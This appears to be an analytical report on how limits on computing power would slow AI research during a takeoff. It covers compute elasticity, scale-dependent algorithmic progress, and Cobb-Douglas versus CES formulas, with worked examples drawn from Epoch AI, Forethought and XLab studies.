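# Compute bottlenecks in AI takeoff models: how research slows when computing power stops growing or falls

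## What computing power does in AI research

An AI takeoff model is a set of equations for forecasting how fast AI improves once AI systems do much of the research themselves. Takeoff is the period between AI automating a large part of AI research and AI far exceeding humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows how long it would last. In some simulations with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the final stage, from an AI that matches the best human researcher to superintelligence, takes months. In others, progress stalls until the developers get more computing power. This stall is due to a compute bottleneck, in which there are plenty of researchers, human or artificial, but too few chips to test their ideas.

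Compute means computing power, which forecasters measure in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in numbers of equivalent chips. AI research needs a lot of it because researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a training method will help. They have to train one model with the change and another without it, then compare them.

### Where the compute goes

An AI company uses compute for research in three ways. First, it runs experiments to find better algorithms. These range from quick tests on small models to large rehearsals, which people in the field often call "derisking runs", according to the research institute Epoch AI. Second, it does the final training run, which produces the model it releases. Third, and most recently, it runs AI workers, which are copies of existing models that write code and monitor experiments for the research staff. The company also uses the same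 chips to serve customers, which is not research.

Research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and more than half in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures from its IPO prospectus reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Serving customers took at most 27% of that. Training, research and internal use together took at least 66%, by the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

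The final training run takes up a small part of the research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) calculates the share for OpenAI and two Chinese developers that had just gone public.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
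| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The estimates for the two Chinese companies use total spending from the listing documents. The cost of each released model is based on the estimated number of operations behind it, priced at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, with assumptions about how busy the chips were. The error bars are wide. One product family, Hailuo, accounts for much of MiniMax's higher figure, and without it MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

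These are shares of spending, and a modeller who wants shares of FLOP has to adjust them because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail and people stop to debug. If OpenAI's other research work got half as many operations per dollar as its final training runs, that work would account for 45.2 / (45.2 + 9.6), or 82%, of operations, compared with 90% of spending. Some of the 90% also went on synthetic data and other work that is not strictly experiment, so for both reasons it overstates experiments' share of operations.

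Outsiders also cannot safely infer experiment compute from the size of the released model, which is often the only number they can estimate. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

The share of compute that goes to AI workers is the least certain of the three. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much its researchers use AI but not what share of compute this takes. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. Counting $7,000 for the top tenth, $600 for the next four tenths and nothing for the rest gives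 a rough minimum of $940 per researcher per day, or about $340 million a year for every thousand researchers. That minimum is under 1% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, though very heavy users at the top could push the true figure well above it.

The share of computing power that AI workers use may not stay small. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about once a month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Six more doublings would multiply that spending by 64, and AI workers would then be competing with experiments for a large part of the company's chips. The trend will probably slow before then, but modelers still have to specify how chips are divided between AI workers and experiments during a takeoff.

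### From research effort to capability

Software efficiency, written S, is how much capability a developer gets per unit of training compute, relative to a base year. If a new method reaches last year's performance with half the compute, S has doubled. Researchers call growth in S algorithmic progress. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses several lines of evidence on language models to estimate that S doubles about every six months. This figure lies between an estimate of eight months for training efficiency, which leaves out gains made after the main training run, and one of about four months based on the falling cost of running a model, which includes some savings on hardware and profit margins. Neither estimate captures abilities that earlier systems lacked altogether, which Eth and Davidson think may matter more than efficiency.

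Multiplying S by training compute gives effective compute, E, the usual measure of capability in takeoff models. A model trained with ten times the FLOP of its predecessor, on software three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about a thousandfold increase in E. If training compute stopped growing, software would have to supply the whole increase, which would take about ten doublings, or five years at one doubling every six months.

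Research effort, R, drives S. It combines labour, experiment compute and research judgement, the last of which forecasters often call research taste: skill at choosing, designing and interpreting experiments. This report uses one law of motion to connect effort to progress:

g = R / S^β

Here g is the growth rate of software efficiency, and the difficulty exponent β sets how fast further gains get harder as S rises. Economists call this kind of model semi-endogenous. Two older takeoff models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, also use one to calculate software progress from research inputs.

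Suppose a laboratory keeps the same staff and the same chips for years, so that R is constant. Its researchers find the easy improvements early, so as S rises, S^β rises with it and the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain. Software keeps improving, but each doubling of S takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β = 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two years and the third takes four.

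For steady progress, effort has to grow by a factor of 2^β each time S doubles. Davidson and colleagues point out that each large advance in capability has historically taken an exponential increase in compute, data and human effort. They also cite an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that each doubling of cognitive input yields 1.2 doublings of software output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If effort rises in proportion to cognitive input, β is the inverse of that figure, about 0.83, with a range from 0.28 to 2.5. At 0.83, effort must grow about 3.2-fold a year for software to double every six months.

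The exponent β matters so much because, during takeoff, better software means more and better AI researchers, so R starts to rise with S. If R rose in exact proportion to S, growth would speed up if β were below 1 and slow down if it were above 1. Progress that accelerates this way on a fixed stock of hardware is called a software intelligence explosion. But R may well rise by less than S does, because doubling the number of researchers does not double the number of chips they can run experiments on.

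### How strongly research depends on compute

Compute elasticity, written ε, measures that dependence. It is the percentage change in research effort for a one per cent change in experiment compute, with everything else held still. Suppose researchers judge that with ten times less compute they would work at 40% of their present speed. Then

ε = log 0.4 / log 0.1 = 0.40

and research is 2.5 times slower. If the elasticity stays constant, the same number converts any other change. Halving experiment compute leaves 0.5^0.4, or 76%, of the speed, and a hundredfold cut leaves 16%.

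The elasticity has to be calculated with logarithms. Dividing the 60% loss of speed by the 90% loss of compute gives 0.67. With that elasticity, a tenfold cut in compute would leave only 21% of the speed, about half the 40% the researchers gave. Treating ε as constant is also a simplification. Under the CES formula, which a later section sets out, the elasticity can change as labour becomes plentiful and compute scarce.

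ε applies only to experiment compute, while E is proportional to training compute. If a company lost nine tenths of its chips and shrank its next training run to match, the resulting model would have a tenth of the effective compute it would otherwise have had, whatever the value of ε.

### A record in which everything grew

Many takeoff models hold compute fixed, but their builders fit them to data from years when compute, staff and algorithms all grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year, from the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Because all the inputs rose at once, it is very hard to tell which of them caused the progress.

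In a hypothetical laboratory, software and experiment compute each double twice a year, while staff doubles once a year. Effort responds to compute with elasticity ε and to labour with elasticity 1 − ε. Steady progress then requires 2β = 2ε + (1 − ε), and any pair of values for ε and β that satisfies this equation fits the past perfectly. If compute stops growing but staff keeps doubling every year, software growth gradually falls towards (1 − ε)/β doublings a year.

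| Compute elasticity ε | β that fits the past | Software doublings a year, before | Long-run doublings a year, compute flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.22 |

So the same history is compatible with both a mild slowdown and near-stagnation. The elasticity has to come from a different kind of evidence, because a longer run of steady growth in everything would satisfy the same equation.

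Measuring research effort by headcount can overstate how much software progress extra labour would produce if computing power stopped growing. In this laboratory, software doubled twice for every doubling of staff, well above the one doubling needed for acceleration. At ε = 0.4, though, doubling labour on a fixed stock of chips yields only 0.86 doublings of software, and progress slows. Eth and Davidson used the number of human researchers as their proxy for effort. They treated limited compute separately, as an obstacle to an explosion, and argued that it might be overcome because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. That reply has some force, but it concerns what researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips, and the headcount data come from years when the stock was not fixed.

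### Three ways for compute to stop helping

"Limited compute" can mean three quite different situations, and a forecast for one of them is no guide to the others.

Work on software intelligence explosions usually assumes that compute stays fixed at its current level while AI labour surges. Effort then rises, perhaps by a lot, and the elasticity determines how much of the added labour is wasted. Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant to isolate the effect of software, but say that it probably would not stay constant in reality. If total compute is fixed, the company can still move chips between experiments, training runs and AI workers.

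Growth in compute might also stop, or slow sharply, before AI takes over much of the research. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* allows for this, since chip production, investment and energy supply could all impose limits. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while OpenAI's own capacity grew about fourfold, and no company can outgrow the world's supply indefinitely. Epoch AI argues that the whole build-out would have to accelerate for scaling to continue, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If compute stopped growing, research effort would not fall, but it would lose one source of growth. With experiment compute quadrupling each year and ε at 0.4, that source had been raising effort by a factor of 4^0.4, or about 1.7, a year. Software progress would then slow over years,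 while training runs would stop adding to growth in effective compute as soon as they stopped getting bigger.

A sudden cut is harsher because the company loses chips it already had, perhaps through a treaty, a government order or a war, and effort drops at once, to 40% of its former level in the tenfold example. The company also has fewer chips to run AI workers, so it loses labour as well as experiments. However, a restriction doesn't always reduce the total computing power in use. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of its possible cyber capabilities, and over the next week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59.2%. OpenAI reports that increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the decline, and the total for reinforcement learning barely changed.

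## How far past algorithmic progress relied on growing hardware

Forecasters who hold compute fixed need a starting rate of software progress. They usually take it from the past decade, when developers had more computing power each year. If some of that progress depended on that growth, the rate is too high for a forecast with fixed compute.

### Two losses from one freeze

More compute speeds up software progress in two ways. First, it lets a laboratory run more and larger experiments, which raises research effort R by an amount that depends on ε. Second, some algorithms save a larger share of the training cost on larger models. For example, an algorithm that halves the cost of training a small model might cut the cost of a large one by 90%. When a developer who already uses that algorithm trains a larger model, measured software efficiency rises without any new discovery.

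A freeze ends both kinds of gain, but they belong in different parts of a model. Experiments belong in R, while the effect of scale belongs in the formula for effective compute:

E = S × T^δ × T

Here T is training compute, S is software efficiency measured on training runs of one fixed size, and δ sets how fast the advantage of known algorithms grows with scale. The usual formula assumes that δ is zero. When efficiency is measured on ever larger models, its logarithmic growth rate is that of S plus δ times that of T. Once T stops growing, the δ term immediately drops to zero. Extra researchers can make up for some of the missing experiments, but they can't restore this term.

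*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws the same distinction using a straight line that relates a model's capabilities to the logarithm of its training compute. An improvement that raises the whole line helps models of every size equally, while one that steepens the line helps large models most.

### The XLab classification

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) sorted the main advances in language models by whether they need scale. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps at high compute but does little, or even harm, at low compute. They measure the benefit as compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new one needs.

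They estimated most gains from published results, then trained two small versions of the language model GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). The compute-dependent group includes the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and mixture of experts, which activates only a few specialised parts of a model for each piece of text. It also includes two more efficient forms of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate words to one another. The compute-independent group consists of rotary embeddings, which encode word order; layer normalisation, which speeds up training; and FlashAttention, which uses a chip's memory more efficiently.

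| Advance | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50M parameters | Gain at 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50× | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | dependent | 7–11× | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary embeddings | independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
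| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1× (2–4× faster by the clock) | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Last three combined | independent | – | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two compute-dependent methods hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one, which fits their classification as compute-dependent. However, I would not rely on the figures for the larger model.

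The paper also reports that both methods had lower prediction error than the unmodified larger model, which should mean a gain above 1 under the paper's definition.

Another problem with the compute-independent results is that their combined gain fell from 3.5× to 1.8× when the model roughly doubled in size. A gain truly independent of scale would not have changed. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the team stopped every run at 50,000 steps, while full training of the standard model takes about 600,000.

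Josephson (2025), a member of the XLab team, suggests in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, but he gives no calculation. Because gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms. With the table's published gains, this method gives compute-dependent advances a share of 86% to 89%, nearly all of it from the transformer and its derivatives.

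### Old and new algorithms side by side

XLab's published gains come from papers with different data and baselines. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new model designs on the same text at a range of sizes. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

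Very little of the algorithmic progress showed up at the smallest scale, where a modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. The separate gains from each improvement multiply to 21.7 times, so the improvements overlap.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM widened as the models grew. Prediction error above the minimum achievable by any model scaled as compute to the power −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components. To match a transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to T^(0.089/0.067). The transformer's advantage thus grows as T^0.33, slightly more than doubling with each tenfold increase in training compute. The exponent 0.33 can serve as an estimate of δ.

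Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Source of gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | yes |
| Better split of compute between model size and training text | 3.7× | yes |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | no |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total in logarithms, but a smaller share of progress would have been lost without more compute. At 2017 compute, the transformer already gave a gain of about 77×, which a laboratory whose compute stayed at that level would have kept. It would have missed most of the later rise to about 1,300×, the product of the two scale-dependent gains in 2023. After switching to transformers, it would have had only the remaining 2.6× to find over the next six years, or about 17% a year.

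These numbers are fragile because they come from extrapolating across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute, from models with at most 29 million parameters. With the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, although scale-dependent changes account for most of the total throughout that range. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better. The study ran no experiments on training data, which may explain part of the remaining gap to 22,000×.

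*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the original source of the 22,000× figure, suggests that progress depended less on scale. It fitted statistical models to past results and found that changes in the scaling exponents contributed very little. But newer algorithms usually came with more compute, so this kind of fit may not reliably distinguish a steeper scaling curve from steady improvement over time. Training older and newer designs at the same sizes is a better test, at least for the designs that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

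Work from 2026 mostly supports these findings, though it doesn't independently replicate them. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues that the 2025 study may understate the role of scale. That study counted mixture of experts as a flat 2× gain, but two other papers estimated the gain at 7× and 20× for large training runs and found that it rises with compute.

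Much less is known about the stages of training after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward its successes. It acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive.

### Why the historical record can't settle it

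The effect of experiment compute on discovery is hard to separate from the effect of research staff, because the two grew together. Economists call this an identification problem. Researchers can train a 2012 design on any amount of compute, but they can't rerun the past decade with fewer chips to see which discoveries would not have been made.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that the inputs to research grew at similar rates. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold. Their calculation treats both as growing threefold, so research effort also grows threefold, whatever weight each input gets. They put growth in software efficiency at threefold too, so each 1% increase in research effort goes with a 1% increase in software efficiency.

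That ratio summarizes the past reasonably well, but it is consistent with any value of ε. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, and that growth is a third possible cause of the same curve.

Estimates of past algorithmic progress also have a selection problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that the models trained with the most compute also tend to be the most efficient for their time. Correcting for this might reduce them by about a factor of ten in total.

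To separate the effects of labour and experiment compute, a modeller needs cases where the two changed at different rates, or the judgement of people who can imagine such cases. Company panel data provide some of these cases, and surveys of researchers provide the judgement.

### Dependence on scale doesn't mean a fixed stock stops progress

If most important advances need scale, a laboratory that loses nine tenths of its chips loses some of the value of its existing algorithms, as well as the experiments it can no longer run. If its stock of chips only stops growing, its algorithms keep all the advantages they have at the present scale, and it can keep running experiments of the present size.

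Josephson reports that Tom Davidson raised two objections to the XLab argument. Davidson said that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though fewer laboratories could afford frontier runs. Josephson replied that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to show which ideas will work at scale. If he is right, a deep cut in computing power would be very damaging, but a company whose stock of chips merely stopped growing would still have hundreds of H100s for these experiments.

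Researchers can also detect an advance at a much smaller scale than the one where it helps most. The modern transformer's 7.9× lead over the LSTM, for example, appeared in tiny training runs of around 10^15 FLOP. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms could look worse than existing methods at small scale and better at large scale, so researchers without enough compute might never find them.

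Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which fixed hardware does eventually stop progress. In the notation used here, it is

E = min(S, T) × T

If T is fixed at 100, raising S from 50 to 100 doubles effective compute, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. They say that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that the usual formula, E = S × T, is wrong. "Conclusively" seems too strong for such a long extrapolation, and the evidence doesn't establish the extreme formula either.

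They also suggest a different explanation for the pattern, which is that developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have the chips for them. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. How much such a search would find is unknown.

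The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial test of whether algorithmic progress needs growing hardware, since export controls limited its access to advanced chips. According to Sanderson and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.8 million on better chips. So a shortage of chips didn't prevent a large gain in efficiency. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most effective methods were compute-dependent, and the rest of the field kept scaling up.

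Forethought argues that scale-dependence could even raise a forecast. Each increase in compute opens a new pool of algorithms that are worthwhile only at that scale. If compute froze at today's level, researchers could still explore today's pool, which might be richer or poorer than earlier ones, but no new pools would open. In the law of motion, this would probably mean a higher β, because the easy discoveries would run out sooner.

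### Correcting the baseline

A modeller should first specify what the baseline rate of algorithmic progress measures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, made by different methods, in which the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every six to eight months. All three cover a period when hardware was growing, so their agreement is little evidence of how fast algorithms would improve on fixed hardware.

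Other choices change the estimate even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached an existing level of capability with the least compute, and includes gains made after pretraining.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, growing compute | 2.8× | 8 months |
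| Forethought | Pretraining, growing compute, 2017–2025 | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Forethought | The same, compute held at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 18 months |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025, all stages of training | 16–60× | 2–3 months |

Forethought's two rows use an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, which extrapolated to 2025.

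If a forecast holds hardware fixed but takes its baseline from years when hardware was growing, the modeller should remove the contribution of scale. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. With δ at 0.33, this growth alone multiplied measured efficiency by 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6, each year. Dividing 2.8 by 1.6 leaves about 1.8× a year, so software doubles every 14 or 15 months instead of every eight. The same correction lengthens Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time to about nine months, but this result is less certain because their figure includes gains made after pretraining and the estimate of δ doesn't.

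The difficulty exponent, β, has to change along with the rate. If effort tripled every year and progress was steady, β is log 3 / log 2.8, or about 1.1, at the uncorrected rate and 1.9 at the corrected rate. If effort grew in proportion to software, progress would be near the border between acceleration and slowdown with a β of 1.1, but would slow markedly with a β of 1.9. A modeller who lowers the starting rate but keeps the old β will still overestimate progress in later years.

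This correction covers only the growth of training runs. The parameter ε already accounts for the loss of growth in experiment compute, so lowering the baseline for that too would count the loss twice. Because δ is based on small experiments and a long extrapolation, it makes sense to also run the forecast with the uncorrected rate, as a fast case. If the forecast assumes hardware keeps growing at its past pace, the measured rate needs no correction because it already includes the benefit of scale.

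## Choosing a formula for research output

Even with a corrected baseline, a forecaster needs a formula for calculating research effort, R, from labour and experiment compute. During a takeoff, AI labour might grow a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same. The two formulas that modellers normally use then give very different values of R.

### Cobb-Douglas

The simpler formula is called Cobb-Douglas:

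R = L^(1−ε) × C^ε

L is labour and C is experiment compute. If we measure both relative to today, research effort R equals 1 today. The compute elasticity ε stays the same however much L and C change. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles R.

With ε at 0.4, ten times as much labour on the same chips gives 10^0.6, or about four times the effort. Each further tenfold increase in labour multiplies effort by about four again, so a thousandfold increase gives 63 times the effort and a millionfold increase about 4,000 times. Effort can grow this way without limit, so a modeller who uses this formula assumes that extra researchers will always find ways to get more out of the same experiments.

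METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls Cobb-Douglas the simplest economic model for output that needs more than one input (METR 2026). It uses the formula to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers, with code and other work as the two inputs. Cobb-Douglas sets no limit on output when only one input grows, but this matters less here because the estimate doesn't involve multiplying either input by a million.

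### A formula with a ceiling

The main alternative is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, the constant is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily labour can replace compute, but the compute elasticity ε changes as the inputs change. The weight α sets the relative importance of compute and labour. If both inputs equal 1 today, α is also today's compute elasticity. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas.

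When ρ is below 0, labour and compute are complements, and fixed compute sets a ceiling on research effort. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and R approaches α^(1/ρ) × C.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, works through an example with equal weights and ρ = −0.2. If compute stays at 1, the ceiling is

0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

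So an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers, working on today's chips, would improve software 32 times as fast as today's researchers do. Software that now doubles in efficiency every six months would double in under six days, at least until the easier improvements ran out.

The ceiling depends heavily on ρ. The table shows research effort relative to today, with equal weights and fixed compute.

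| ρ | σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

For a tenfold increase in labour, it hardly matters whether ρ is 0 or −0.2. Forethought argues that values in this range give similar predictions until labour has grown about a hundred-thousandfold. That threshold seems too high, because Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) already gives three times as much research effort as CES with ρ = −0.2 at a thousandfold increase, and 16 times as much at a hundred-thousandfold.

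Davidson also describes α as less important than ρ and sets it at 0.5 throughout, but the ceiling is sensitive to α. As a multiple of today's pace, the ceiling equals today's compute elasticity raised to the power 1/ρ. With ρ at −0.2, raising the elasticity from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the ceiling from 98 times today's pace to 13 times. A modeller with an estimate of today's elasticity should use it for α instead of assuming equal weights.

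### The elasticity rises as labour grows

Under CES, the compute elasticity at any point is

ε = αC^ρ / [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]

In Davidson's example, the elasticity of research output with respect to compute starts at 0.5. If labour rises a thousandfold, L^ρ falls to 1000^(−0.2), or about 0.25, and the elasticity rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or about 0.8. Research then depends much more on compute, because compute is scarce relative to labour.

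| Labour relative to today | Compute elasticity | Slowdown from losing 90% of experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.6× |
| 10 | 0.61 | 4.6× |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 6.8× |
| 100,000 | 0.91 | 8.4× |

This is a problem for anyone who estimates the elasticity by asking today's researchers. Suppose they correctly say that losing 90% of their compute would make them 3.6 times slower. That answer describes the first row of the table, but takeoff happens further down. A forecaster who applied the same figure after labour had grown a thousandfold would predict a slowdown of 3.6 times, when the formula gives 6.8. (The logarithm of 3.6 gives an elasticity of 0.56 rather than 0.50, because the elasticity also rises during the cut itself, as compute becomes scarcer.)

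One survey answer also can't fix both α and ρ. It gives the slope of the curve near today's position, and many curves with different ceilings share that slope. The forecaster needs a second estimate from somewhere else on the curve, such as how fast researchers think they could go with unlimited labour. If today's elasticity is ε₀ and the ceiling is M times today's pace, then

ρ = log ε₀ / log M

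With ε₀ at 0.4, a ceiling of 10 gives ρ = −0.40 and a ceiling of 100 gives ρ = −0.20. The ceiling is a guess about a situation nobody has experienced, so ρ will be much less certain than the elasticity.

### Which value of ρ?

Lacking direct evidence from AI research, Epoch AI borrowed an estimate from US manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in that sector is about 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that complementarity this strong would make a software intelligence explosion end early. With equal weights, a ρ of −0.4 would cap research at about six times today's pace.

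Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. He thinks the right value for AI research is higher, most likely between −0.2 and 0. In earlier work, he and Eth assumed a value of 0, which he now considers slightly too high.

Several of his reasons concern how economists obtain their estimates. They typically observe places or periods in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also count workers without allowing for workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster, which would be a large part of a takeoff.

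The estimates also tend to cover short periods. If a factory gets twice as many workers and no new machines, the workers get in each other's way at first, but managers can eventually reorganise production around the extra labour. Davidson cites a 2003 hypothesis by the economist Charles Jones that, for this reason, ρ is low in the short run and close to 0 in the long run. AI researchers who think very quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks, in which case the long-run value would apply almost from the start.

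These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't establish a different one. To choose a value of ρ, Davidson relies mainly on the maximum research speed each value implies. He finds a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, given what he and the AI researchers he has talked to think abundant labour could do, including designing better experiments and running them with less compute. With equal weights, these limits rule out ρ below about −0.3 and make ρ below −0.2 unlikely.

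This argument derives ρ from a judgement about the ceiling, so the resulting formula can't be evidence that the ceiling is high. The formula only describes the path from today's speed to that ceiling. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed. When ρ is close to 0, it is also clearer to argue about the ceiling than about ρ, because a change from −0.2 to −0.1 looks small but raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024.

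Davidson's last objection is that CES with a negative ρ is a "weakest link" formula, in which the scarce input limits output, whereas a company needs only one good route to better AI. Some routes may depend on large experiments and others mostly on labour, and the company can choose the one with the most favourable ρ. If so, a single fixed ρ would be too pessimistic for large changes in labour, even if it described today's research correctly.

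### The objection about starting conditions

A CES curve with equal weights bends around whatever mix of labour and compute the modeller sets to 1, and Davidson sets today's mix to 1. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected that this treats present staffing as special.

The reader imagined a company with the same resources as OpenAI, but whose employees think at a tenth of the speed and whose best researcher is only about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Such a company might make progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By the same reasoning, a company whose employees all matched OpenAI's best researchers and thought ten times faster than OpenAI's staff might progress ten times faster or more. It would be surprising if the gains from better researchers ran out at exactly the level of OpenAI's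 current staff.

With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights at OpenAI's position, the gains from adding labour do run out near that level. The slow company would be ten times slower than OpenAI if it had about 1/32 of OpenAI's effective labour. But multiplying OpenAI's labour by 32 would make research only 3.2 times faster, and no amount of labour would make it more than 5.7 times faster.

The slow company could make the same calculation about itself, setting its own position to 1 with equal weights. It would conclude that no amount of labour could make it more than 5.7 times faster. But OpenAI is already ten times faster with the same chips, so the two calculations can't both be right.

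The contradiction disappears if the two companies have different weights. On the curve centred on OpenAI, compute matters much less to the slow company, whose elasticity is 0.20 instead of 0.50. Its ceiling is therefore 0.20^(−2.5), or about 57 times its own pace, which is the same speed as OpenAI's ceiling of 5.7 times OpenAI's pace. So assuming equal weights means making a claim about how much extra compute would help a company today, and that claim needs evidence.

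Davidson points out that AI companies pay top researchers very high salaries, which suggests that extra labour is valuable, and that their researchers keep asking for more compute, which suggests that extra compute is valuable too. Neither input seems to be a hard bottleneck at present. But in the slow company, the staff couldn't write code fast enough to use the chips they already had, so they would have no reason to ask for more.

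That answer explains how the two companies could differ, but it implies that better researchers have helped a great deal up to the present level and would help much less beyond it. Davidson concedes that this might have to be a "weird empirical coincidence". He also doubts that extra chips would be useless to the slow company, which could run automated searches over many model designs or do all its experiments at full scale. Salaries are also weak evidence because, as another commenter argued, companies may pay for famous researchers partly to impress investors.

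The same reader raised a historical objection that is harder to answer. The reader estimates that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, while labour has grown by three or four. If ρ is −0.4 and the weights are equal today, the elasticity of progress to compute in 2012 must have been between 0.98 and 0.99. Doubling the number of researchers would then have sped up progress by less than 2%, which is hard to believe. If ρ is −0.2, the elasticity of progress to labour in 2012 would have been 0.09 to 0.14, which is low but easier to believe.

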